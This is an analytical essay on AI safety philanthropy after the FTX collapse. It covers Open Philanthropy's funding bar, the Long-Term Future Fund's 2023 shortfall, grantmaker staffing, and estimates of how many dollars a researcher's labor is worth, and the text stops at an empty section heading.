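Karnofsky expected longtermist funding to stay flat or rise in the coming years, despite the higher bar. If it stayed flat, about 45% of the money would shift away from the kinds of projects Open Philanthropy used to fund and toward better ones that had no other donor. He expected to end more grants than usual, though he said Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organizations time to plan.

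### The 2021 calculation after the collapse

Todd's 2021 formula still gives a surplus after the collapse. A 55% fall reduces $46 billion to $20.7 billion. At his 2% rate, that yields $414 million a year, which is $189 million more than his wage bill of $225 million.

If capital falls 70% from its 2021 total, a surplus of $51 million remains. The surplus disappears only when capital falls 76%, to $11.25 billion. The most pessimistic estimate, which uses the Forbes figure for Moskovitz and counts nothing from FTX, is almost exactly that amount.

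By this measure, the movement still had more than enough money to employ its members, even after losing one of its two largest fortunes. But the income was 1.8 times the wage bill, down from 2.7 times in 2015, so the movement had less money relative to its size than when Todd began warning about talent gaps.

Yet Open Philanthropy was rejecting projects like those it had recently funded, and by the summer of 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money. Part of the explanation is that the formula leaves out spending outside the longtermist portfolio, such as global health. About 70% of Open Philanthropy's grants through 2022 had gone to such work. The same share of its 2022 total would be about $455 million, more than the $414 million of income in the calculation.

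The formula also assumes a spending rate, which donors choose. At Todd's 2%, the roughly $6.4 billion that remained for longtermist causes would support $129 million a year, about what those causes received from all donors in 2019. At 8%, the rate for spending the money down over 20 years, it would support $515 million a year. Open Philanthropy was probably spending around $195 million a year, which was too much if 2% was the prudent rate but left room for another $320 million if 8% was.

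Whether an applicant gets a grant depends on how fast funders choose to spend. A project just below tier 5 in early 2023 might have been useful and had a capable person ready to start, but gone unfunded because Open Philanthropy was keeping the money invested for projects it expected to find later. To the applicant this is a shortage of money, but to the donors it is saving, which is sensible if later projects turn out to be better than the ones they reject.

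The FTX collapse took away far more wealth than grants, because the founders had been giving away only a small part of their fortune. Their $16.5 billion would have yielded $330 million a year at 2%. The Future Fund had granted perhaps $150 million to $200 million in its nine months, and some of that was never paid. The lost grants hurt grantees immediately, while the lost wealth affected people who had planned projects and careers around money they expected the founders to give later.

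### The markets recover

By the middle of 2023 the American stock market had recovered to within about 6% of its record high, counting dividends. Meta, formerly Facebook, was still 26% below its peak but higher than at any time since January 2022. Moskovitz's fortune was about $7 billion below its peak. The movement's committed wealth outside FTX was probably close to what it had been in 2021.

Two percent of the $29.6 billion outside FTX in Todd's table is $592 million a year, which leaves a surplus of $367 million after wages, nearly twice the figure for November 2022. But Open Philanthropy had set its new longtermist bar when its assets were close to their lowest value. In the spring of 2023, Berger expected Open Philanthropy to recommend just over $700 million of grants that year, about 8% more than in 2022. It was still reconsidering how much of its money should go to longtermist work.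 Meta's rising share price did not help researchers whose applications fell below the bar unless a funder decided to spend more.

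## Who in AI safety was short of money in 2023, and why?

Small grantmakers were running out of cash while the largest donors' fortunes recovered. In 2021 John Wentworth had told aspiring independent researchers that the field had money. For years, grantmakers had told him they could fund every alignment project they liked and still have money left over. In July 2023 he reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (Wentworth, 2023) that this had reversed within the past month or two.

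Wentworth was not a grantmaker and said he was only passing on what he had heard in casual conversation. He reported that Lightspeed Grants, a new funder, had received far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for his own work, could no longer afford every grant it wanted to make. He advised applicants to ask for less, although grantmakers had always told him that most people asked for too little. He also expected grants for training and recruitment to make less sense, since the field could not pay the people it already had.

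Most of the people who replied agreed that the field was short of money but disagreed about when the shortage began. One thought it began when FTX collapsed, and another thought it had lasted at least several months. Staff at FAR AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, replied that it could "definitely use more funding".

### Two crowded grant rounds

Lightspeed Grants, run by Lightcone and funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, had planned to give out $5 million. About 600 applicants asked for $150 million in total, or $350 million if they got everything they could use, so the planned budget was about 3% of the smaller sum. According to its launch post, about five people judged the applications. The Nonlinear Network, which let applicants approach several donors at once, received about 500 applications in its first round. Most of the applicants had not applied to funds like the Long-Term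 Future Fund.

Requests alone are weak evidence, as the Future Fund's open call had shown, so the quality of the Lightspeed applications matters more. One evaluator judged them by the standard of earlier rounds at the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and found $15 million to $20 million of grants worth making. Lightspeed expected to distribute $5 million to $10 million, a quarter to two-thirds of that. A commenter on Wentworth's post built a rough model that put the high-quality requests at only $2 million to $3 million, in which case Lightspeed had enough money. But the model's range ran from $25,000 to $25 million, while the evaluator's estimate was based on reading the applications.

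### The Long-Term Future Fund's shortfall

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had been spending more than it received. Donors gave it $7.4 million in 2022, and it paid out between $9 million and $12 million a year around then, depending on the count and the dates used. It spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023 and had $993,000 left on July 3 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Individual donors were giving it roughly $100,000 a month. Its managers had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that cleared their funding bar.

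The fund then appealed to the public in Linch (2023), in which the fund manager Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, set out the sums for the next six months.

| Item | $ million over six months |
|---|---|
| Grants at $1 million a month | 6.0 |
| The fund's share of running costs | 0.2 |
| Total wanted | 6.2 |
| Donations expected from individuals | 0.7 |
| Open Philanthropy's match, at two dollars for one | 1.4 |
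| Total expected | 2.1 |
| Gap | 4.1 |

The target of $1 million a month is the cost of funding everything above the bar the managers set after November 2022. That bar was stricter than the one they used for most of 2022, so the funding gap understates the amount of work that met the older standard but went unfunded.

The fund's $4.1 million gap was about $680,000 a month over six months. The lower figure that many people quoted, $450,000 a month, comes from a September 13 update, after the appeal had begun to work. By then the fund had received or been firmly promised about $1.1 million, which matching raised to $3.3 million, or $550,000 a month, leaving it $450,000 a month short of its target. Zhang judged that the fund was "no longer very funding constrained" for the next six months, though it could still make good grants with more money.

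### Open Philanthropy's two-for-one match

Open Philanthropy supplied 40% to 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022 through fixed grants. In 2023 it replaced them with a promise to add $2 for every $1 that others gave over six months, up to $3.5 million.

Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) both wanted more distance from each other. Asya Bergal, who was about to step down as the LTFF's chair, worked at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy wanted to limit the damage that either organization's reputation could do to the other, and the LTFF wanted applicants to be able to disagree with Open Philanthropy without fearing for their funding.

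Matching also changed what a small donor's gift achieved. Before, an extra dollar from the public might lead Open Philanthropy to give the fund a dollar less and spend it elsewhere, but with matching it brought the fund two more dollars. The match added value overall only if the fund used those two dollars better than Open Philanthropy otherwise would have.

The switch to matching made the fund's income less stable, since the fund now lost three dollars for every dollar a donor withheld. It did not by itself create the gap, because with $700,000 of public donations, Open Philanthropy would pay $1.4 million over six months, close to its average in 2022. The match was also capped at $3.5 million, which would run out once the public had given $1.75 million, so the fund needed another $950,000 in unmatched donations to reach its target.

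Parikh's gut impression was that $100 in hand was worth as much to the fund as $140 three months later. One reader found this implausible and asked why the fund didn't pay researchers half their grants now and the rest when money arrived. The reader argued that this would support 14 people instead of 10. Zhang answered that even a 12-month grant was hard on an independent researcher, and that people paid for three months would spend much of the time looking for other jobs. The fund also couldn't plan around money that donors had only thought about giving. The exchange suggests that the managers expected their worst shortage to last months rather than years.

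### What more money would have paid for

The Long-Term Future Fund published fictional grants, based on real applications, to show donors what their money would fund. Its managers score applications from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average score exceeds a threshold. Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each range of total spending and combined them into the fictional grants. The table gives some of the AI examples.

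| Raised over six months | Score needed | Grants that this level would add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Not stated | Four months' pay for a vital senior contractor at a leading safety organization ($40,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | A year's pay for a machine learning PhD to develop a new interpretability method ($120,000); four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
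| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a gifted master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year of theoretical research for a computer science PhD whose earlier training grant had produced little ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a notable institution ($40,000) |

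The threshold was 2.9 when the fund published the list. The fund had about $1 million in reserves and firm promises, so without new donations it would have had to raise the threshold again. By mid-September it had $3.3 million, enough to cover everything in the first two rows and about half of the $5 million row.

The pool of applicants had also changed. Before November 2022, the fund accepted every application that scored at least 2.0, and too few did for it to spend $7.5 million in any six months. By the summer of 2023, accepting every application that cleared that bar would have cost $7.5 million. On its old income, the fund would have had to raise the bar even if no donor had disappeared.

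Zhang described the typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a top university who wanted 6 to 12 months' pay for a research project. The applicant's mentor might like the project, but the fund's managers did not find it compelling. This applicant would have been just above the funding bar before November 2022 and a bit below it afterwards. The fund's scores are rough because managers don't bother to score clearly good or bad applications precisely, but they are most reliable near the bar, where the shortage affected applicants.

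Fund managers asking for donations have an incentive to describe their rejected projects as excellent. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager and the head of Lightcone, was more guarded than most. He thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, but he was unsure about the value of funding beyond $2 million.

### Large grants and small ones

A reply to Wentworth's post compared how many grants Open Philanthropy and the LTFF made in 2022, and how large they were.

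| AI safety grants in 2022 | Open Philanthropy | LTFF |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 53 | 135 |
| Average grant | About $1.3 million | $38,000 |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |

The LTFF made two and a half times as many grants as Open Philanthropy with about a fourteenth of the money. If every grant takes similar work to assess, a grantmaker with little time will prefer large grants. Giving away $1 million takes 26 grants of the LTFF's average size, whereas Open Philanthropy's average grant is more than $1 million. The reply suggested that a known organization might therefore find it easier to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than an individual would to get $10,000 from the LTFF. A grantmaker can also judge a group with a track record more quickly than a stranger.

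Another commenter thought the real divide was between people whom grantmakers knew and people they didn't. The two divides overlap because well-known people can start organizations more easily, and organizations publish more and hold events where grantmakers meet their staff.

Other funders' decisions also favored established groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $13 million to AI safety in its first round of 2023, up from $7 million in all of 2022, and the recipients included FAR AI and Redwood Research, another technical safety nonprofit. Open Philanthropy spent much of its limited staff time renewing existing grants, and it set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person to change careers. New groups had to meet that bar without a track record, and an individual who needed $40,000 depended mostly on the LTFF and a few temporary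 programs.

The drop in funding also affected established groups. The Center for AI Safety described itself as short of funding in a reply to Wentworth, eight months after its large grant from Open Philanthropy. FAR AI argued in its own reply that organizations also needed to drop habits they had formed when money was plentiful. Some, including FAR AI, were leaving cash in accounts that earned no interest when government money market funds paid about 5%. On $1 million, the difference is about $50,000 a year, more than an average LTFF grant.

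Some of the available money could not easily reach the researchers who needed it. According to another reply, rich people had begun to approach a few professors who worked on AI safety, but the professors had no good way to spend the money. To pass it on to independent researchers, they would have had to act as grantmakers under university rules. A professor could therefore be declining donations while the LTFF was rejecting applications from the professor's former students.

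### When each cause began

AI safety lost FTX's money in November 2022, and several of Wentworth's readers said the shortage began then, but Wentworth didn't notice it until the following summer. A delay is unsurprising because researchers who received 6- or 12-month grants in 2022 still had income well into 2023, Open Philanthropy rescued some of FTX's grantees, and the LTFF had reserves.

The Long-Term Future Fund's threshold increases fit this account. The fund raised its threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 at the end of 2022 because the whole field had less money, then raised it several more times in 2023 because the fund itself was running out of cash. The threshold peaked around September, according to the fund's later payout report. Wentworth was probably hearing about the 2023 increases, which began in July.

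FTX's collapse also contributed to Open Philanthropy's higher bar for grants, which took effect at the start of 2023. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, explained that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. The collapse cut Open Philanthropy's forecast of all future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. By default, Open Philanthropy assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total funding, so halving the forecast doubles that value, and projects have to be better to justify their cost.

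Spending on technical AI safety did not fall under the higher bar. Open Philanthropy recommended about $25 million in these grants in 2022 and a similar amount in roughly the first nine months of 2023. Applicants who now fell below the bar went to smaller funders, which had lost donations in the same crash.

Applications were already growing before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The LTFF received an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, so ChatGPT can explain at most about 21 of the 55 extra monthly applications. Most of the increase came during the boom, when the Future Fund was offering money and telling people to be ambitious.

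Funders had also paid to train some of the new applicants. In June 2022 the LTFF gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, an eight-week program that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. A year later, Habryka attributed part of the fund's backlog to SERI MATS participants who wanted to continue the research they had started there. He thought their applications were better than usual.

New interest after ChatGPT fits Wentworth's date best. Two people who replied to him had left large technology companies that year. One left Waymo, the self-driving car company, in March after layoffs there increased the workload. The other left Amazon after layoffs and because OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March, made safety work seem more urgent. Their accounts point to a weak job market as well as interest in AI. The LTFF's applications had already doubled before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that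 ChatGPT made an existing shortage worse.

Less money and more applications contributed roughly equally to the fall in the LTFF's acceptance rate, from 37.4% between January 2022 and April 2023 to 19.3% in the next 11 months. Judging by its grant total and acceptance rate, the fund made about 20 grants a month from roughly 55 decisions in the first period. In the second, it made about 14 a month from 75 decisions. The drop in approvals alone would have lowered the acceptance rate to about 26%, and the rise in decisions alone would have lowered it to about 27%. However, some of the extra decisions may have cleared a backlog.

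One of Wentworth's commenters estimated that funding for the whole field had been flat for two years while the number of researchers grew about 30% a year, which would mean that funding per researcher fell by about 40%. Berger estimated that opportunities above Open Philanthropy's bar for catastrophic risks had grown faster, by about 50% a year, though he thought the growth might be slowing. At that rate, a funder with a flat budget that can afford everything above its bar one year can afford only two-thirds of it the next.

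### Was grantmakers' time the real limit?

One of Wentworth's commenters had asked Open Philanthropy's staff about the shortage at a conference. The staff said they had too few qualified AI safety grantmakers to give money out fast enough. If they were right, the field's largest donor had money it wanted to spend, and others were short of money because Open Philanthropy was short of grantmakers.

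Open Philanthropy's grants for reducing catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while its program staff in that area only doubled, so each person handled about three and a half times as much money. Berger wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly. In September 2023, it advertised jobs on all its catastrophic-risk teams because they felt "pinched" (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

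Technical AI safety had the worst shortage. Three people who had worked on technical grants left for other roles in 2021, and for a while nobody led the program. Ajeya Cotra began making grants in late 2022 and spent her first few months on applicants who had lost FTX money. In the autumn of 2023 she was still the only person working mainly on technical grants, and she put off open calls because she couldn't have kept up with the applications. In *New roles on my team*, from October 2023, she estimated that with more staff her team's giving "could pretty readily double or more".

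Open Philanthropy had been short of staff since 2021, but FTX's collapse probably made the shortage visible. For most of 2022, applicants could go elsewhere. When the Future Fund closed, the field lost the fund's money and its regrantors' judgment, and applicants turned to Open Philanthropy, which had one person to assess technical proposals.

Open Philanthropy's later spending fits Cotra's estimate. In 2024, after hiring more people and without lowering its standards for grants, the organization committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety, about twice the 2022 figure. But AI was also advancing quickly, which made more kinds of research possible, so hiring may not explain the whole increase.

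Other evidence suggests that staff time was only part of the problem. Cotra noted that Open Philanthropy gave considerably more to technical safety in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, with fewer people working on it. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) called the $50 million rate of spending too slow. He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants.

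Peter Favaloro, who took over Open Philanthropy's technical grants in late 2024, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back spending, a problem that lukeprog was still reporting in 2026. But he also wrote that when his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised at how few excellent projects were ready to start. This is hard to reconcile with the LTFF's long list of projects it couldn't afford, unless the two funders meant different things by "excellent". Many LTFF applicants wanted a few months' pay to try out research, and Open Philanthropy may have been looking for more developed projects.

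If staff time had been the only limit, Open Philanthropy could have given more money to the LTFF, which had already assessed hundreds of small applications. The LTFF's share of running costs was about $400,000 a year, 3% of the $12 million it wanted to grant. One of Wentworth's commenters suggested that the LTFF ask Open Philanthropy for more. The LTFF's remaining funding gap in mid-September was $2.7 million over six months, less than 0.4% of the more than $750 million Open Philanthropy gave away that year. Open Philanthropy chose to cap its match instead, partly because it wanted the LTFF to become more independent.

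Individual researchers and the LTFF were short of money in 2023. Open Philanthropy had money but lacked staff, and had reservations about how much more to give through other funders. Public donations met the match in full, and by the spring of 2024 the LTFF's funding bar had fallen back to its early 2023 level, though it was still higher than before FTX failed. Even so, the fund had recommended only about $570,000 of grants a month since May 2023, little more than half its target.

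The case for giving the LTFF more depended on whether its next grants were as good as Open Philanthropy's. The LTFF's best guess was that they were similar, though it called that a loose statement. EA Funds had begun working with outside investigators to compare them.

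## How far did the exchange rate between dollars and researcher labor move?

An extra dollar did more for AI safety in mid-2023 than in 2021, so a researcher's work was worth fewer dollars. The size of the drop is hard to estimate because nobody measured the exchange rate regularly. Most estimates come from leaders of effective altruism organizations, who answered different questions about different people in different years.

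### What leaders would have given up to keep a hire

In August 2017, 80,000 Hours asked leaders how much money would have made up for a typical recent hire being unavailable, to them or anyone else, for three more years. The median answer was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one, according to 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). 80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) reports the answers to almost the same question, asked in June 2018. The table divides the three-year sums by three to give annual figures.

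| Hire | Year | Median per year | 10th to 90th percentile, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 2017 | $330,000 | $170,000 to $6.3 million |
| Senior | 2018 | $1 million | $130,000 to $6.7 million |
| Junior | 2017 | $83,000 | $10,000 to $330,000 |
| Junior | 2018 | $150,000 | $20,000 to $1.1 million |

The median for senior hires tripled in a year, but this is probably noise. Only about 25 people answered, the average for senior hires fell slightly, and 80,000 Hours described the answers as very similar to the previous year's. Leaders also rated their shortages from 0 to 4. The average rating rose from 2.6 to 2.8 for talent and from 1.1 to 1.5 for funding, which if anything points to a lower exchange rate. The Centre for Effective Altruism found that such ratings had again changed very little by mid-2019. Because the survey's median can triple when little has changed, the survey cannot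 detect a shift of a third or a half in the exchange rate.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours also asked leaders what Open Philanthropy should pay immediately to add one person to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. Spread evenly over a 20-year career, the length Todd assumed in 2021, that is $125,000 a year.

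But the median leader surveyed was indifferent between one good hire now and two equally good hires two years later, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year. At that rate, most of a career's value comes in its first few years, and $2.5 million corresponds to about $730,000 a year. The same answer is therefore consistent with yearly values that differ by a factor of almost six, depending on the discount rate.

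### Why the surveys probably overstated the rate

In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), 80,000 Hours warned readers not to rely on these figures because most respondents had probably thought about the question for only a couple of minutes. They could easily picture losing a colleague, but it was harder to picture everything they might do with the money. They may also have forgotten that a departure frees up managers' time.

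An organization's answer also depends on how much it values extra money. If it can raise funds whenever it wants to expand, more money is nearly useless to it, so it would need a huge sum to make up for losing even an ordinary employee. That sum reflects its access to donors much more than the employee's value. Someone choosing between a job there and earning to give could donate to a group that was short of money, where each dollar would do more.

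80,000 Hours drafted a question that would avoid this problem. It asks a leader to imagine a genie offering either a new applicant or a sum of money to distribute among any organizations the leader chooses. The applicant is better than the next-best candidate by as much as the last hire had seemed to be. The sum that makes the two offers equally attractive would be much closer to an exchange rate for the whole field.

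Another check comes from the 2017 survey, in which the median leader thought that doubling their organization's funding over three years would let it do 28% more good, and that doubling the pool of talent would let it do 40% more. This implies that a 1% increase in talent was worth about as much as a 1.4% increase in money. For an organization that spends $150,000 per staff member, one more person would be worth about $200,000 a year. The true figure would be higher, since twice as many applicants would not mean twice as many staff. The 2017 medians for junior and senior hires were on either side of $200,000, but the average answer for a senior hire was more than $2 million a year.

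### Todd's figures for 2021

In his July 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd estimated how much a donor would have to give each year to be as valuable as a person who suited a given role. For a leadership role, such as running a large project or judging grants, the figure was typically more than $3 million, and often more than $10 million. For a supporting role, it was $400,000 to $4 million.

He also estimated that someone with a 10% chance of succeeding in a leadership role could expect to add $300,000 to $2 million of value a year, so he must have valued some successful leaders at $20 million a year. In the same article he valued an average member's work at $50,000 to $500,000 a year, so the exchange rate depended on the person.

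Compared with the 2018 medians, Todd's figures are at least three times as high for senior people and between 3 and 27 times as high for junior ones. Much of the difference could come from how the estimates were made. Todd gave only his own view, he specified that the person was a good fit, and his leadership roles included founders and grantmakers who could release millions of dollars. The survey's senior hires were mostly directors and chief executives, and its junior ones included administrators and event organizers. The figures are consistent with a rise in the exchange rate, but they do not show how large it was.

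### After the shortage began

The clearest statement from 2023 is a reply to Wentworth's *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, and it doesn't include a number. FAR AI's representative said the organization would still rather hire someone above its bar than have them earn money and donate it to FAR AI, but that the comparison was "getting a lot closer than it used to be". People with excellent earning prospects and a limited fit for AI safety might well do more good by donating.

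For example, suppose a software engineer could donate $200,000 a year. If FAR AI would still rather hire the engineer, their work is worth more than $200,000 a year after subtracting their pay. If FAR AI would rather have the donation because the engineer is a weaker researcher, their work is worth less than that. Two years earlier, Todd had encouraged people who were already earning to give to consider seriously whether they could switch.

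*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024) gives the most direct estimate for AI safety. Its author asked blog readers with experience in AI alignment to compare several goods, including $1 million in the hands of a smart grantmaker who shared their values, with one extra graduate of a training program like MATS (formerly SERI MATS). The median across 50 usable responses was $125,000 per graduate, so the $1 million was worth eight graduates. Answers varied widely, and the author recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point.

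That $125,000 covers a graduate's whole future contribution. About 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, according to the program's own figures in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. That makes the value per person who enters the field about $156,000, or $31,000 a year for someone who stays five years. This is presumably net of salary, since someone would still have to fund the work.

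In 2018, leaders valued an AI safety researcher at $2.5 million, twenty times the 2024 figure. But they were valuing someone who could already get a job at a leading organization, and comparing that person with Open Philanthropy's money. 80,000 Hours thought some of them might have had in mind the last dollar Open Philanthropy would ever spend, perhaps on global health thirty years later. The 2024 respondents compared an average trainee with money that a good grantmaker could spend well. These differences could account for most of the gap.

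Leaders of effective altruism organizations still valued hires highly in 2024. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta coordination forum 2024 talent need survey*, they estimated that filling a role rather than leaving it empty was worth an average of $272,000 for a junior hire and $1.45 million for a senior one. These averages are well below those from 2017 and 2018, but Rethink Priorities cautioned against reading this as a fall, because the earlier question was about losing an existing employee who could not work for anyone for three years, while the 2024 question was about a vacancy whose missing candidate could work elsewhere.

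Rethink Priorities also asked how much money a major funder would have to gain to offset the community losing a potential recruit's lifetime of work. The average answers were $2 million for someone like a typical junior hire and $7.3 million for someone like a senior one. The movement's leaders evidently still valued people in the millions, while readers who knew AI alignment valued a new researcher at about $125,000.

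The exchange rate for grantmakers seems to have been very high again by 2026. lukeprog estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably bring forward more than $30 million of grants by about a year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At a 16% discount rate, the median in the 2018 survey, a year's delay makes a grant 14% less valuable, so moving $30 million a year earlier is worth about $4 million and moving $100 million is worth about $14 million. Those sums are close to what Todd would have accepted in place of a leader in 2021.

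### The rate that the funding bar implies

Todd's guesses about the longtermist funding bar offer a way to estimate the movement without asking anyone what a researcher is worth. He put the bar at 10 units of good per dollar in 2015, 2 in 2021 and 3 in July 2022. The bar is the value of the last dollar spent, so

researcher's worth in dollars = units of good from a year's work ÷ units of good from the last dollar.

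If a researcher produces the same amount of good every year, their worth in dollars rises fivefold between 2015 and 2021 and then falls by a third. The table assumes that a researcher produces 2 million units of good a year and earns $100,000. Todd gave no figure for 2023, so the last row is an extrapolation. It assumes that FTX's collapse doubled the bar, in line with Open Philanthropy's rule that halving total funding doubles the value of a dollar.

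| Date | Bar | Worth before pay | Worth after pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 2021 | 2 | $1 million | $900,000 |
| July 2022 | 3 | $667,000 | $567,000 |
| Early 2023, if the bar doubled | 6 | $333,000 | $233,000 |

Subtracting pay makes the swings larger. The researcher's worth rises fivefold and then falls by two-thirds before pay, but rises ninefold and then falls by about three-quarters after pay, because the salary stays at $100,000 while everything else changes. Subtracting the cost of management time has the same effect. In an example from 80,000 Hours, three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, and each would use up $100,000 of a manager's time. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the next best but adds five times as much after that cost ($50,000 against $10,000), and the weakest adds nothing.

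By the same method, the dollar value of someone working on global health would have moved much less, because large projects such as bednet distribution keep the funding bar in that field steadier. Todd put GiveWell's bar at 10, then 7, then 8, so the value would have risen 43% and then fallen by an eighth.

The ratios in the AI safety calculation are only as reliable as Todd's three numbers, which were impressions in units he never defined. If the bar had been 6 in 2015, the rise before accounting for pay would have been threefold. The dollar amounts are even less reliable, because the figure of 2 million units is invented. For example, a researcher who produced 4 million units would have been worth $2 million in 2021.

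The assumption that a year's work always produces the same amount of good is also doubtful. A researcher with a large computing budget and a capable assistant probably gets more done than the same researcher working alone on a six-month grant. If so, the boom raised the value of a year's research as well as lowering the value of a dollar, and the bar understates how far the exchange rate moved.

### Why the rate can move more than the money

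Economists have a standard way to let both values change, called a constant-elasticity model. It combines money and labor into a single output:

output = [a × money^ρ + (1 − a) × labor^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here labor is the number of researcher-years, and money is all spending except researchers' pay. The parameter a sets how much money matters relative to labor, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is the usual measure of that ease. If the exchange rate rises by 1%, a field that maximizes output from its resources will increase its money per researcher by σ%.

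To get the exchange rate, divide the extra output from one more researcher-year by the extra output from one more dollar. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

exchange rate = [(1 − a) ÷ a] × (money ÷ labor)^(1/σ).

This rate is before subtracting the researcher's pay. When σ is very large, the exponent is close to zero and the rate barely moves, because money and people are nearly interchangeable. As σ approaches zero, the model approaches Cotton-Barratt's formula, in which the scarcer input alone determines the amount of work and adding more of the other has no value.

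If a field lost half its money and its number of researchers grew by 20%, money per researcher would fall to about 42% of its old level (0.5 ÷ 1.2).

| σ | Calculation | New rate as a share of the old | If the old rate was $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42^0.5 | 65% | $650,000 |
| 1 | 0.42^1 | 42% | $420,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.42^2 | 17% | $170,000 |

The exchange rate moves more than money per researcher only when σ is below 1. When the field loses money, each remaining dollar becomes more valuable and each researcher becomes less productive, because there is less equipment and support to go around. Both changes lower the exchange rate, which is the value of a researcher's labor divided by the value of a dollar. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement of its pause in November 2022 argued similarly that FTX's collapse had left the field's talent, ideas and vetting capacity unchanged,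 so the marginal returns to money should have been unusually high.

Nobody has measured σ for AI safety. It is probably low over a few months, because donors cannot turn money into experienced researchers that quickly and unpaid researchers cannot stay for long. Over several years it should be higher. A commenter on the 2024 blog survey wrote that adding one person to a MATS cohort cost $20,000 to $25,000. Another objected that this leaves out what others had already spent on the person's education, and that the last person admitted would be weaker than a typical graduate. Even if the full cost were several times higher, money could produce new researchers within a year or two. A sudden loss of money should therefore move the exchange rate sharply at first and less later.

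By the rounded figures in Todd's surplus calculation, the movement's wealth per member rose by two-thirds, from $4 million in 2015 to $6.7 million in 2021. For that increase to raise the exchange rate fivefold, σ would have to be about 0.3.

With σ that low, the 55% loss of wealth by November 2022 would have cut the exchange rate to about 8% of its 2021 level, even if the number of people had stayed the same. A researcher whose work was worth $1 million a year in 2021 would have been worth about $80,000, less than a typical salary. Yet in July 2023 FAR AI still preferred hiring a good candidate to receiving that person's donations. Either the fivefold rise is too large, or wealth is a poor measure of the money available to the field.

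By Todd's figures, the movement gave away $160 million in 2015 and $420 million in 2021, while its membership tripled. Grants per member therefore fell from $64,000 to $56,000, so if the model used grants instead of wealth, the exchange rate should have fallen slightly. The 2021 rise appears only if the model counts money that donors had not yet given. Counting that money was reasonable, since donors could save a dollar for later, but it made the estimate depend on a forecast of what they would do.

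Based on the bar calculation and the model, it seems plausible that the exchange rate for an ordinary AI safety researcher fell by between a half and three-quarters from 2021 to 2023. The surveys are too noisy to confirm or rule this out.

### Salaries barely moved

Pay for independent researchers hardly changed during the downturn. Wentworth expected to make about $90,000 in 2021. In the summer of 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money, the full-time research grants it used as examples were $80,000 to $120,000 a year. If pay had followed the exchange rate, researchers' salaries would have risen several times over by 2021 and collapsed by 2023.

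Pay at organizations was higher. *Ryan Kidd's quick takes* collects salaries from the 2019 to 2023 tax filings of many AI safety and effective altruism nonprofits, and the most common figure in 2023 was about $178,000. The filings mainly cover executives and the best-paid staff and leave out many people who earned less than $100,000, so this figure can't safely be compared with the 80,000 Hours remark in 2019 that a typical salary was under $100,000. Even if the two were comparable, they would show pay roughly doubling between 2019 and 2023, a period that included both the boom and the bust.

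Kidd found that groups of similar size, such as Redwood Research and FAR AI, paid quite different amounts for equivalent roles, and suspected that the main reason was how much funding each had. These pay differences are small compared with the swings in the exchange rate.

Nonprofits have little reason to match pay to value. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* quotes an analysis of more than 27,000 American nonprofits, which found that chief executives' pay depended strongly on what similar-sized organizations paid and only modestly on performance. An employer that sets salaries by what others pay will hardly notice a change in what researchers are worth. In the 2024 leaders' survey, the median leader valued senior staff four to five times as highly as junior staff, but Rethink Priorities thought the difference in pay at many organizations was probably smaller.

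Some hires may be worth only about what they cost. The median leader in that survey valued a second-choice junior candidate at about $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be close to the cost of a hire. An organization in that position gains almost nothing from one more ordinary junior applicant, though it might pay a great deal for a senior one.

Measured by salaries, the exchange rate between dollars and researcher labor changed little between 2021 and 2023. Salaries are easy to observe and useful for working out how many people a budget can employ. But someone deciding whether to donate or do research needed to know how much more than their pay their work was worth, which salaries don't measure.

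### Adding money and people together

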